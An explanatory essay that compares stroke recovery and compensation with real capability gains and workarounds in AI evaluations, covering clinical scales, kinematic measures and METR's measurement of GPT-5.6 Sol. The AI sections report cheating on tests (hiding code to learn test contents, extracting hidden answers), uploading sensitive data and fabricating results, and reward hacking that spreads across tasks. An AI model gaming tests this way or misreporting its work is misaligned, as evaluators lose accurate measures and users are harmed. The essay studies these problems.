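# Separating true capability gains from compensatory workarounds in AI evaluations

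## Recovery and compensation after stroke, and the same problem in AI tests

A person who loses the use of an arm after a stroke may later be able to do an everyday task again. Clinicians call this recovery if the old movement has returned, and compensation if the person has found a new way to do the task. A test score often does not show which happened. People who evaluate AI models have a similar difficulty when a model's score goes up.

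Suppose two stroke patients each move forty small wooden blocks over a partition in a box in one minute. One reaches as most healthy people do, by straightening the elbow and bringing the upper arm forward. The other hardly straightens the elbow and leans the whole trunk forward to reach the blocks. Both score forty. If both scored twenty a month earlier, they have improved by the same amount, and the score can't distinguish an arm that works again from one that is as impaired as it was. This trunk lean is common. *How deep is your recovery?* (Caronni, Amadei and colleagues, 2026) describes stroke patients who reach for a glass almost entirely by bending forward, barely extending the arm.

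### Two words and three levels

Researchers long used the vocabulary loosely. Smith and Stinear (2016), in *Plasticity and motor recovery after stroke*, still complained that authors used terms such as "functional recovery", "motor recovery" and "compensation" interchangeably. The most influential attempt to standardize the meanings is a 2009 paper by Levin, Kleim and Wolf, who defined recovery and compensation separately at three levels. The levels come from the World Health Organization's classification of functioning and disability and are, in plain terms, nerve tissue, movement and task.

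In nerve tissue, recovery means that tissue the stroke stopped from working works again, while compensation means that other brain regions take over what the damaged region did. A textbook from Human Kinetics explains that this takeover is possible because the brain holds several maps of the same body parts, and that performance often declines in whatever the networks that take over did before. *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke* (Sauerzopf, Chavez Panduro and colleagues, 2024) summarises the definitions for movement and task. A patient compensates in movement by using an alternative pattern of joints and muscles, and in the task by using a different limb from the one used before the stroke.

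By that summary, the patient who leans is compensating in how they move but not in which limb they use. Caronni and colleagues read the 2009 paper more strictly. They quote it as requiring the patient to do the task "in the same manner as healthy controls", which the leaning patient does not do.

Later definitions came from the Stroke Recovery and Rehabilitation Roundtable, an international group of researchers that first met in 2016. *Agreed definitions and a shared vision for new standards in stroke recovery* (Bernhardt, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) defines true recovery as the return of some or all of the behaviour that was available before the injury. True recovery requires neural repair, and nearly every patient achieves some of it, though it is rarely complete. The group calls the process leading towards it "behavioural restitution", a "return towards more normal patterns of motor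 control with the impaired effector" (the affected body part, such as a hand). Compensation is reaching a goal by substituting a new approach for the old one. It doesn't need neural repair, though it may need learning. *Standardized measurement of quality of upper limb movement after stroke* (Kwakkel, Van Wegen and colleagues, 2019), from a later meeting of the group, distinguishes restitution, which restores the quality of movement, from compensation, in which patients learn to use the capacity they have left.

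Caronni and colleagues doubt that recovery and compensation are really distinct. Months after a stroke, they argue, the lost neurons have not grown back, so any further improvement must come from surviving neurons that strengthen their connections or make new ones. At the level of neurons, even the best recovery of movement is therefore compensation. The label also depends on how the task is defined. A patient who cannot walk and learns to use a wheelchair has recovered locomotion but compensated for the loss of walking. Caronni and colleagues propose specifying which variable has improved, at which level, and during which task, and then asking how deep the improvement goes. This is a good objection to using the phrase "true recovery" without those details. The practical difficulty remains, however, because even after the task and level are specified, a count of blocks does not show whether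 the patient's elbow straightens.

### What the clinical scales record

Clinicians distinguish impairment from function. Smith and Stinear define impairment by the ability to perform a movement and function by the ability to perform a task.

The Fugl-Meyer assessment is the usual scale for impairment. The therapist asks for particular movements of the shoulder, elbow, forearm, wrist and fingers and grades each from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 66 points in the arm (Huang and Krakauer, 2009, *Robotic neurorehabilitation*). There are many tests of function, two of which appear in *Commercial head-mounted display virtual reality for upper extremity rehabilitation in chronic stroke*. The Action Research Arm Test has 19 items in four groups (grasp, grip, pinch and gross movement) and a maximum of 57 points. The Box and Block Test, which the two patients above were taking, counts the 2.5-centimetre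 cubes a person moves from one compartment to the other in a minute.

A task score cannot separate recovery from compensation because the body has more joints than most tasks need. Many combinations of trunk, shoulder and elbow movement bring the hand to the same place, and the tester records only that the hand got there, or how quickly. Some tests record slightly more. Roby-Brami, Jarrassé and Parry (2021), in *Impairment and Compensation in Dexterous Upper-Limb Function After Stroke*, note that tests of activity often deduct points when a patient ignores instructions about timing or movement quality. But these deductions are combined into a single total, so a reader cannot tell which points were lost for those reasons.

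Researchers disagree about whether the Fugl-Meyer distinguishes recovery from compensation. Huang and Krakauer call its motor section resistant to compensation, whereas Sauerzopf and colleagues list it with the Action Research Arm Test as a scale that does not tell the two apart. The test's format gives Huang and Krakauer some support, because a patient who leans forward when asked to extend the elbow scores very little. But three grades per movement is coarse, and according to Kwakkel and colleagues, the first Roundtable had already agreed that standard clinical measures do not capture movement quality well enough to show whether recovery or compensation produced a change. The Fugl-Meyer seems to leave some room for compensation, though less than a task test does.

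In practice, either kind of score can improve without the other. Huang and Krakauer describe two systematic reviews of robot-assisted therapy in which patients improved in motor control or on impairment scales but showed no consistent gain in daily activities. This may be because the scales for daily activities mostly measure compensation, or because the gains in movement were too small to matter at home.

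Ordinary therapy shows the opposite pattern. Smith and Stinear review studies in which patients regained about 70% of the Fugl-Meyer points they had lost, so someone who starts at 26 out of 66 has lost 40, regains 28 and ends at 54. In one of these studies, with 93 patients, those whose main motor pathway still worked followed this rule regardless of how much arm therapy they received, which ranged from none to 803 minutes. Smith and Stinear conclude that early therapy improves function chiefly by promoting compensation in the nervous system and does little to restore the damaged networks. The 70% rule needs caution because a substantial group of patients do not fit it and, as Roby-Brami and colleagues say, researchers still dispute what it means. It is hard to dispute, though, that compensation makes trials difficult to interpret. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that researchers commonly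 test treatments that allow compensation and measure the outcome with scales that cannot detect it, so a trial can show that a treatment works without showing whether it restored lost function or helped patients compensate.

### The same levels in an AI model

Developers of AI models are often in the same position as those trial researchers. They change something, usually the training, and test the model on a set of tasks before and after. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs it on the tasks and collects its answers. The transcript is the full record of the model's messages, actions and observations during a task. The final score is typically the share of tasks that the model passed.

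These line up roughly with the three levels of Levin, Kleim and Wolf.

| Level after stroke | Recovery | Compensation | Counterpart in an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve tissue | Tissue that stopped working works again | Other brain regions take over | The model's internal computation |
| Movement | The earlier movement pattern returns | A different pattern, such as a trunk lean | The recorded steps in the transcript |
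| Task | The patient does the task with the same limb as before | The patient uses another limb | The result, and the score that sums it up |

The comparison fits worst in the middle row. A patient's movement carries the block across, and some parts of a transcript similarly record the actions that produced the result, such as a command that deleted a file. But a transcript can also contain the model's written reasoning, which may not be the computation that produced the answer. AI researchers have the advantage in the top row. With access to a model's parameters, they can record its whole internal computation, and they can run identical copies of the model under different conditions, which nobody can do with a patient. However, being able to record the computation doesn't mean they can interpret it.

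### Three explanations of a higher score

A test might consist of a hundred faulty computer programs, with a model scoring one point for each repaired program that passes a set of automatic checks. If last year's model scored 40 and this year's scores 60, what explains the increase?

The new model may be able to repair faults that the old one could not have repaired under any conditions. This is a true capability gain, meaning that the ability the test is meant to measure has increased, and that the increase remains when the model can't reach the score by other means.

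The ability may also have been there already and become easier to reach. Perhaps the old model could repair the extra twenty programs one time in ten, and further training has made it reliable. Or perhaps the new harness lets the model run its program before submitting it, and the old model would have done as well with the same chance. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for bringing out the best performance a model is capable of, whether by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Neither "recovery" nor "compensation" clearly describes this case. The closest clinical parallel is probably learned non-use, where a patient stops using an arm that still has some function.

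The remaining explanation is a workaround, meaning any route to a passing score that does not need the ability the designers set out to measure, whether or not it breaks a rule. The model might search the web and copy a published repair, or write a program that only prints the outputs the checks look for. Copying the repair resembles compensation fairly closely, since the program does work afterwards, just as the leaning patient's blocks do end up on the other side. Printing the expected outputs, the equivalent of a patient tipping up the box, is worse than anything the leaning patient did because it leaves the fault in place.

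A single rise of twenty points can include all of these. Which ones count as true gains depends on what the test was for, much as the wheelchair counted as recovery if the task was locomotion and as compensation if it was walking. Finding and copying a published repair is a workaround if the designers wanted to know whether a model can diagnose a fault by itself, but it is part of the job if they wanted to know whether a company could hand its repairs over to the model. Psychologists and test designers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can lose construct validity without any change to its questions if models find a way to the answers that the designers did not think of.

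The analogy between stroke and AI is this report's own, and neither field has established it. Its main weakness is that a model has no earlier, healthy state to recover. For a patient, recovery means regaining the way they moved before the stroke. Nobody can observe how the same patient would move today had the stroke never happened, as Caronni and colleagues concede, so clinicians use measurements from healthy people instead. Whether those are the right norm is open to argument, but they at least stand in for the patient's own healthy movement. A model has no earlier, healthy way of repairing programs. It may reach a correct answer by a method no human programmer would use, and that is not evidence that the ability is missing. The term "recovery" therefore does not carry over to AI, and "true capability gain" has to be judged by what the test was for and whether the performance survives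 when the conditions change.

There are four views on what an evaluation must measure. The first is that only the result matters, so if the patient moves the blocks across or the program runs, the evaluator doesn't need to know how. The second is that the evaluator should also measure how the patient or model performed the task, using the patient's joint movements or the model's transcript and internal computation. The third is that the evaluator should block the workaround and test again, as Kwakkel and colleagues recommend for one reaching test, in which the tester straps the patient's trunk to the chair. The fourth is that any score is a lower bound, so evaluators should see the best performance that anyone can elicit before they accept a claim about what a patient or a model cannot do.

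## The view that the result is what counts

For many stroke patients, compensation is the only improvement available. *Stroke Rehabilitation Reaches a Threshold* (2008) reports that more than half of people with severe weakness in one arm regain upper-limb function solely by using the less-affected arm. Someone who learns to button a shirt this way needs less help getting dressed. It seems perverse for an evaluator to record no improvement because the old movement has not returned.

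Researchers at Penn State and the University of Southern California went further and deliberately trained the better arm. Their randomised trial, *Targeted Remediation of the Ipsilesional Arm in Chronic Stroke* (2026), followed 53 people who scored 28 or less out of 66 on the Fugl-Meyer assessment and could not grasp and release objects with the impaired hand. For five weeks, 25 of them practised dexterity exercises and virtual reality games with the better arm, while the other 28 had the same amount of standard therapy for the impaired arm. Those who trained the better arm became 5.87 seconds faster (95% confidence interval 2.85 to 8.89) on a timed test of hand tasks, such as picking up small objects and turning over cards. This 12% reduction in time lasted for six months.

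By Levin, Kleim and Wolf's definition, these patients were compensating in the task because they were using the other limb. But the arm they trained was also partly recovering, because a stroke affects the better hand too. In Penn State's *Targeting the 'good' arm after stroke leads to better motor skills*, Robert Sainburg, one of the researchers, says the loss of coordination is perhaps 10 to 25%. A patient who wants to eat without help has little reason to care whether the improvement is called compensation or recovery.

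The trial also shows that someone has to choose which result to count. The researchers found no significant effect on the Barthel Index, a scale of independence in everyday activities, or on patients' own ratings of what they could do with their hands. Candice Maenza, the trial's first author, argues that people who can fasten a button a little faster are more willing to try it alone. That may be right, but the measures closest to daily life did not detect such a benefit. Anyone who holds that only results matter should give those measures more weight than a six-second difference on a hand test.

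A company that uses a model to repair its software has much the same interest as the patient. If the program works and keeps working, a copied repair is good enough. Human programmers look things up all the time, and their employers expect them to.

The argument is most persuasive where the result is harmful. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into a protected machine, and the intended way in is a flaw in the machine's network software. The model never finds the flaw, but it finds an administrator's password in a forgotten file and logs in. If the test is meant to measure the ability to find software flaws, the evaluator may fairly give this workaround no marks. But a risk assessment should count it as a success, because real intruders use forgotten passwords too, and recording a failure would mislead the machine's owner.

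### Whose method is the right one

Asking for a particular method can also be prejudice. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model which matches or beats people by a different strategy does not really have the ability. They give the example of addition, where a model might learn a general procedure that differs from the one people use. If the procedure works on any pair of numbers, the difference is no reason to deny that the model can add.

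They also describe a bias in test design that makes evaluators too quick to conclude from a failure that the ability is missing. In one case, researchers had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

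Another case is still in dispute. Language models do well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. The number of correct answers is not enough to determine why the models failed.

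One might object that human thinking is the natural yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point, but they reject treating each feature of human thinking as a requirement, because defining an ability to include human biology makes it logically impossible for a computer to have it, and no experiment could show otherwise.

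None of this shows that the result is all that matters. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, however many of those sums it got right, because it could not handle a new one. Their standard is whether the method is general, which is still a fact about the method. A defender of results can fairly reply that a broader test would include sums missing from the table, and so expose it without anyone looking at how the model works. But no test covers every sum, let alone every faulty program, so much of the disagreement is about how far an evaluator can extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones.

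### A definition of capability, applied to workarounds

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what it means to say that someone *can* do something. One long-standing answer is that they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this answer to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling its answers, it reliably succeeds across instances of the task when its output is best explained as directed at the task.

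They want the definition to meet three requirements. First, success should be reliable, because a program that emits random words will occasionally answer any question correctly. How reliable depends on the ability, they add, and for a harmful one a single success may be enough to cause concern. Second, a failure in poor conditions should not count as proof that the ability is missing. Third, success should not be a coincidence. In their example, Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries and is always right. His perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries if he has seen all these vases before and memorised the labels, or if he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

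Harding and Sharadin can say that a model "tries" to do a task without assuming it has a mind with intentions. Their test has two parts. The output should change when an evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, it still gives the right answer to 23 + 34, but replacing 23 with 24 no longer changes the output, so the output was not directed at addition.

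Workarounds do not pass this test. An example is the model whose program only prints the outputs that the automatic checks look for. If the evaluator replaced those checks with others that test the same behaviour, a real repair could stay the same, but this program would have to change. It depends on the choice of checks, which should not matter, so it was not an attempt at a repair. The run is therefore neither a success nor a failure at repairing programs, and is not evidence about that ability.

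Copying a published repair, by contrast, passes both parts as long as someone has published what the model needs. The model copies a different repair when the fault changes, and rewording the request makes no difference. Harding and Sharadin's account allows for this. Kevin, who memorised the labels, could work perfectly well for an auctioneer who only handles vases he has seen, so he has the ability in that job, though not in general. By the same reasoning, a model that copies can repair programs in a company where all the faults are common, but cannot repair a fault that nobody has met before. The stroke patient who leans also passes, at least for moving blocks, since the hand goes wherever the blocks are, though straightening the elbow is a separate ability.

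This seems about right, and it mostly fits the view that the result is what counts. The method can be very strange, as long as the success is not an accident. But the definition depends on what best explains an output, and results alone don't always show that. Harding and Sharadin concede that their test cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves nothing to hold constant. In such cases, they say, an evaluator may have to look inside the model.

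### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had to decide how much credit to give workarounds. It was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and got three very different results depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

METR wanted to measure the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, based on how long the task takes a person. It gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models usually succeed less often as the tasks get longer, so METR can estimate the length at which the success rate falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon would mean that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours,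 regardless of how long the model itself takes.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In some runs, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would later have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

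Imagine that a model attempts one long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats its way to a pass. If the evaluators count the cheating runs as failures, its success rate is 30%. If they count them as successes, it is 70%, and if they throw them out it is three out of six, or 50%. Had the model cheated in all ten runs, the three rates would be 0%, 100% and no figure at all. Over the whole set of tasks, the same choice gave these estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

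| Treatment of a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count it as a success | more than 270 hours | none given |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The lowest would, by Transformer's comparison, put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That figure may be too low, because it counts every task on which the model cheated as a failure, and a model may well use an exploit on a task it could have done honestly because the exploit is quicker. It could also be too high, since any cheating that the evaluators missed counts as a success under all three treatments. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions can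 affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have produced a different figure for the same model.

The figure of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, but the longest tasks take a person about a day, and METR describes the figure as well beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable measurements. More long tasks would not fix a second problem, which is that each task's length is the time a person needs to do the work as intended. If a model extracts the answer from a hidden file, the relevant length is the time a person would need to find the file, which might be ten minutes. Counting that run as a success credits the model with a day's programming when it may have done only a short search.

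Harding and Sharadin would recommend discarding the runs, since their procedure throws away outputs that were not attempts at the task. They also warn that the evidence weakens as fewer attempts remain, as happened here. Several of the long tasks that would have been most informative had no data left, and the top of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the bottom. The remaining runs may not be representative either. If a model cheats mainly on the tasks it finds hardest, the remaining runs will make it look better than it is.

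So the evaluators relied instead on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared with them and on the long-term trend across models. They concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. That conclusion is plausible, but this evidence supports it less strongly than a measurement of their own would have. They worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says that the review did not alter its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

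Someone who cares only about results could defend the 270 hours on the grounds that a pass counts however the model achieved it. I doubt that many people who use the number would agree. Customers want software that works, and their own problems don't come with the answer in a hidden file. The exploits do matter to a risk assessor, because a model that can find a concealed test suite may be able to find other things people have concealed. But they are evidence of an ability to break into systems, which needs a separate test with task lengths based on how long break-ins take.

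### What the route predicts

The main reply to this view is that how a model or patient gets a result helps predict what will happen in other settings and later on. The method can also do immediate harm. OpenAI found that in about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from its employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, Transformer reports. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. An evaluator who only checks whether the program runs will miss a data leak, even though a defender of the view could reply that the leak is also a result.

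Prediction matters most when developers reward the result in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. If a workaround earned the reward, training strengthens the workaround. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, warns that this problem, called reward hacking, can raise scores "without improving task performance". A common form in its coding tasks was copying a published fix. The developers had a separate AI agent search the training tasks for loopholes that allowed reward hacking. It found many they had not noticed, and they kept closing them and searching again until the agent found no more.

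Workarounds learned this way can carry over to other tasks in forms that nobody trained. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small language models on a toy task that a model could pass by overriding the program that verified its answer. The models were first fine-tuned on synthetic examples, then trained with reinforcement learning, and then tested on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. One model cheated on 3% of these problems before any of this training and 38% afterwards, and another, specialised in code, rose from 4% to 41%. On HumanEval the models cheated in a different way, by writing the answers to the visible tests directly into their programs. The paper infers that they had learned a general disposition to exploit whatever was being rewarded, more than any particular trick. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the rates varied a good deal between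 model families, so the figures are a poor guide to what a frontier model would do.

Useful habits may spread too. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. The usual evidence that such training worked is a higher score on a benchmark with the same format as the training tasks, so they tested the model on six outside benchmarks. On one of these, the original model's failures had mostly been near misses, with the typical failed run still passing 86% of the tests it was meant to pass. After training, the model implemented the whole specification and based its own tests on what the user had asked for rather than on the code it had just written. A model that had learned to hard-code the expected answers could show the same improvement on a benchmark that resembled the training data, but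 nobody would expect it to do as well on a new job.

Evidence that compensation causes later problems for stroke patients comes mainly from rats. Allred, Maldonado and colleagues (2005) damaged the area that controls movement and touch on one side of the brain, which impairs the opposite forelimb. For ten days, one group of rats practised reaching with the good forelimb while a control group did not. Both groups then practised the same task with the impaired forelimb for another ten days. Compared with the controls, the rats that had first trained the good limb improved little with the impaired one, and they went on avoiding it for longer when supporting themselves. The damaged areas were similar in size in both groups, so a larger injury does not explain the difference. A count of successful reaches after the first ten days would presumably have favoured the rats that later did worse.

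In *Experience with the “Good” Limb Induces Aberrant Synaptic Plasticity* (2015), a team led by Soo Young Kim looked for the cause in the brain. They stimulated the surviving tissue around the injury to map which parts of it moved the impaired limb, and used an electron microscope to count connections between neurons. In rats that had trained the good limb, a smaller area controlled the impaired one. The tissue also contained more connections, but the rats with the most connections tended to reach worst. The team thinks many of the extra connections may have come from the opposite side of the brain. Thomas Carmichael, a neuroscientist who was not involved, commented in the Society for Neuroscience's *Compensatory Rehabilitation Limits Motor Recovery After Stroke* that current rehabilitation "may actually be working to reduce the overall level of recovery".

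That goes beyond the evidence. Even in rats, the effect depends on the circumstances, as *Use it and/or lose it* (Allred, Kim and Jones, 2014) explains. Learning a new skill with the good limb alone was harmful, but unskilled use and using both limbs together were not. The harm also disappeared when researchers cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In a doctoral dissertation, *Behavioral experience effects on forelimb strength recovery and corticostriatal axonal plasticity*, 14 days of training the good limb did not make later rehabilitation less effective in rats with a different kind of stroke, caused by blocking a large artery. *Motor compensation and its effects on neural reorganization after stroke* (2017), a review, describes the effects of compensation on function as mixed.

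The evidence in people is thinner. According to *Technology-Based Compensation Assessment and Detection of Upper Extremity Activities of Stroke Survivors*, a 2022 review, frequent compensation may lead to chronic pain in overused joints and poorer recovery of the impaired arm. But in the 2026 trial, patients who trained their better arm did not end up with a significantly worse impaired arm than patients whose therapy had concentrated on the impaired one. The trial's patients had severe impairments and were at least three months past their strokes, so they may have had little recovery left to lose. The rats had trained their good limbs within days of the injury, when the brain was reorganising fastest. A therapist could reasonably teach compensation to a patient like those in the trial but be slower to teach it to someone who had a stroke last week.

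Only some workarounds in AI cause this kind of later harm. A rat's brain changes with everything the rat practises, whereas a model's parameters normally change only in training. A model that finds a hidden answer file during an evaluation is therefore the same model afterwards, although the evaluator has a misleading score. The comparison with the rats becomes much closer if the developer then uses such runs as training data or rewards them.

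### Claims that need only the result

Some claims are only about whether an event happened, such as that a patient got dressed without help, a program now runs, or a model obtained a password. For these claims, the result is enough. The evaluator still has to check the event itself, because a passing score can occur without it, as when a program only prints the expected outputs. One break-in by any route also shows that a model is *at least* that dangerous, provided the same kind of opening exists outside the test. A failed attempt doesn't show that the model is less dangerous, because the model may have been given a poor prompt or too little time.

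A claim about a particular job needs a little more evidence. An employer who wants routine repairs can accept copied ones, just as the auctioneer can accept Kevin's memory. But the employer has to know that the published repairs will be available at work and that the faults will be familiar, which requires knowing that the model copies.

The result alone can't support a claim that goes beyond the conditions of the test. "This model can do 11 hours of programming" is such a claim, because people will read it as being about programming in general. Other examples are "training made the model better at repairing programs" and a therapist's forecast that an arm will go on improving at home. The evaluator needs some evidence of how the result was achieved to support these claims, either from the agent's recorded steps or from a second test that blocks the workaround.

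## The view that the manner of performance must be measured: movement analysis after stroke

A therapist can see a patient lean, but such impressions are hard to compare between patients or from month to month. Stroke researchers who think the manner of a movement matters therefore record the body's position many times a second. From these recordings they calculate kinematic measures, which describe how the patient moves, including speed, smoothness and how far each joint turns. These measures can differ between two patients with the same score. But many of them are based only on the hand, which can move almost normally while the rest of the body compensates.

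### From markers to measures

*Upper limb kinematics during the first year after stroke* (Thrane, Sunnerhagen and Alt Murphy, 2020), from the University of Gothenburg, used the everyday task of drinking from a glass. The patient sits with one hand near the edge of a table, reaches for a glass 30 cm from the edge, takes a sip, puts the glass back and returns the hand to where it started. Five cameras track reflective markers on the hand, wrist, elbow, shoulders, breastbone and forehead. Other laboratories strap motion sensors to the body or use a depth camera made for video games, which is cheaper and needs no markers.

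The cameras produce a list of positions. The researchers filter out measurement noise and divide each small change in the hand's position by the time it took, which gives the hand's speed at every moment. They also need a rule for when the movement begins and ends, since even a resting hand is never perfectly still in the data. In Gothenburg, the movement begins when the hand exceeds 2% of the peak speed of the reach and ends when the hand slows to 2% of the peak speed of the return. The time between these two points is the movement time, and the highest speed during the reach is the peak velocity.

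A healthy person's hand speeds up once and slows down once on the way to a target, so a graph of its speed has a single peak. After a stroke, the hand often slows and speeds up again several times, and researchers count these velocity peaks. To avoid counting noise, Thrane and colleagues count a peak only if the speed has risen by more than 20 millimetres per second since the last low point, with at least 150 milliseconds between peaks. The drinking task has four phases apart from the sip, each with at least one peak, so the lowest possible count is four.

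A count of peaks treats a slight hesitation and a full stop alike. A finer measure uses jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes:

smoothness score = ½ × ∫ j(t)² dt × T⁵ / L²

Here j(t) is the jerk at time t, T is the duration of the movement and L is the length of the hand's path. The integral adds up the squared jerk from start to finish, and a lower score means a smoother movement. The factor T⁵/L² cancels the units and prevents a slow reach from seeming smooth merely because it is slow. The smoothest possible straight reach therefore scores 360 whatever its length or duration. If the hand covers the same distance in the same time but stops once halfway, the score is at least 16 times as high. *Hand Dominance Influences Motor Recovery Trajectories Following Stroke* (Gutterman, Fluet and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind and takes its logarithm, which keeps large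 ratios manageable.

Studies also differ in how they measure how far the hand strays from a straight line. *Improvement After Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy* (Kitago, Liang and colleagues, 2012) divides the area between the hand's path and the straight line by the area of a semicircle drawn on that line, so a straight path scores 0 and a semicircular one scores 1. Gutterman and colleagues divide the length of the path by the straight-line distance. About two weeks after a stroke, their patients' hands travelled roughly twice the straight-line distance.

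These measures describe only the hand, so researchers need the other markers to find out how the elbow and trunk contributed to the reach. They draw one line from the shoulder to the elbow and another from the elbow to the wrist. The angle between the two directions is 0° when the arm is straight and grows as the elbow bends, so the change in this angle during the reach shows how much the elbow extended. Trunk displacement is the furthest that the breastbone marker moves forward from its starting position.

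Scano, Guanziroli and colleagues (2025), in *Kinematic instrumental assessment quantifies compensatory strategies in post-stroke patients*, measured 36 patients and 17 healthy people as they reached forward. In the most severely impaired patients, the elbow moved an average of 13°, compared with 41° in healthy people, while the trunk tilted forward 4.4° instead of 0.8°. The researchers classed elbow movement as typical of a reach and trunk tilt as compensatory. They put smoothness in a hybrid category because it belongs to the movement itself but compensation can also alter it.

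An experiment with 53 patients shows why that caution about smoothness is justified. *Dissociating Sensorimotor Recovery and Compensation During Exoskeleton Training Following Stroke* (Nibras, Liu and colleagues, 2021) analysed four weeks of practice in a device that supports the arm with springs and records the angles of its joints. The patients moved a cursor to catch ladybirds on a screen, and by the end all of them moved it more smoothly. The study also examined which joints moved together. In healthy people, raising the shoulder was closely linked to one rotation of the forearm, while sideways rotation of the shoulder was almost independent of the elbow. Only 19 patients came closer to the healthy pattern in both respects, while the other 34 moved further from it in at least one.

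The Fugl-Meyer assessment of impairment did not distinguish the groups either. Patients who moved towards the healthy pattern gained 14.1 points on average and the others gained 12.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The division into two groups is crude, because it counts a patient who moved slightly away from the healthy pattern the same as one who moved far from it. Even so, smoother hand movement is not enough to show that a patient has regained their old way of moving.

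### Splitting a reach between arm and trunk

Suppose two patients have to press a switch 30 cm in front of the hand. The distance the hand moves forward is the distance the trunk carries the shoulder plus the distance the arm adds by straightening. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Illustrative 30 cm reach | Both patients before therapy | Patient A after therapy | Patient B after therapy |
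|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk carries the shoulder forward | 18 cm | 6 cm | 20 cm |
| Arm adds | 12 cm | 24 cm | 10 cm |
| Arm's share of the reach | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Movement time | 3 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |

The two patients' task times have improved equally, but A now reaches mostly with the arm, while B has become faster at leaning. To compare a patient with healthy people on measures where a higher number is worse, Thrane and colleagues divide the healthy median by the patient's value. If the healthy median for trunk displacement in the same task is 3 cm, A has gone from 17% of normal to 50%, and B has fallen to 15%.

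The accuracy of the split between arm and trunk movement depends on where the markers are. If a patient also twists the trunk, the shoulder can come forward by several centimetres while the breastbone hardly moves. A calculation based on the breastbone would count those centimetres as arm movement, so it is safer to use a marker on the shoulder as well.

A more serious gap is that the table shows only what B did, and B's arm may be able to do more. Kitago and colleagues note that patients may keep compensating out of habit even after the nervous system has recovered enough for a more normal movement.

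### Removing the room for compensation

The simplest way to find out whether B needs to lean is to strap the trunk to the chair. If B can still press the switch, the leaning was at least partly a habit. If the hand stops well short, the arm cannot yet reach the switch without the trunk's help. Trunk restraint measures the arm's ability more directly than a free reach does, but it is a less reliable guide to what the patient will do at home, where the trunk is free to move.

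A patient held by a strap can still compensate in other ways, such as raising the shoulder or swinging the elbow out. Kitago and colleagues prevented most of these by having patients reach across a table at shoulder height. The table and chair held the trunk in place, a splint kept the wrist and hand still, and a cushion of air under the forearm removed friction. Patients could move only the shoulder and elbow, in a single plane.

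This works because a position on a flat table has two coordinates and the arm reaches it with two joint angles. Since the elbow bends only one way, each hand position corresponds to exactly one pair of angles. In a free reach, the target has three coordinates, but the shoulder and elbow alone provide four rotations, as Nibras and colleagues count them, so the patient can reach it in more than one posture even without leaning.

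Researchers call a test of this kind a performance assay, meaning a movement test designed so that compensation cannot help. The Stroke Recovery and Rehabilitation Roundtable, the group whose definitions of recovery and compensation appear earlier, recommends four:

- grip strength, which measures weakness in the hand
- precision grip, the force of a pinch between thumb and finger
- finger individuation, the ability to move one finger while keeping the others still
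- planar reaching, the supported movement across a table.

Planar reaching is useful partly because of abnormal muscle synergies, in which muscles at different joints involuntarily contract together. A common one bends the elbow when the patient tries to lift the arm.

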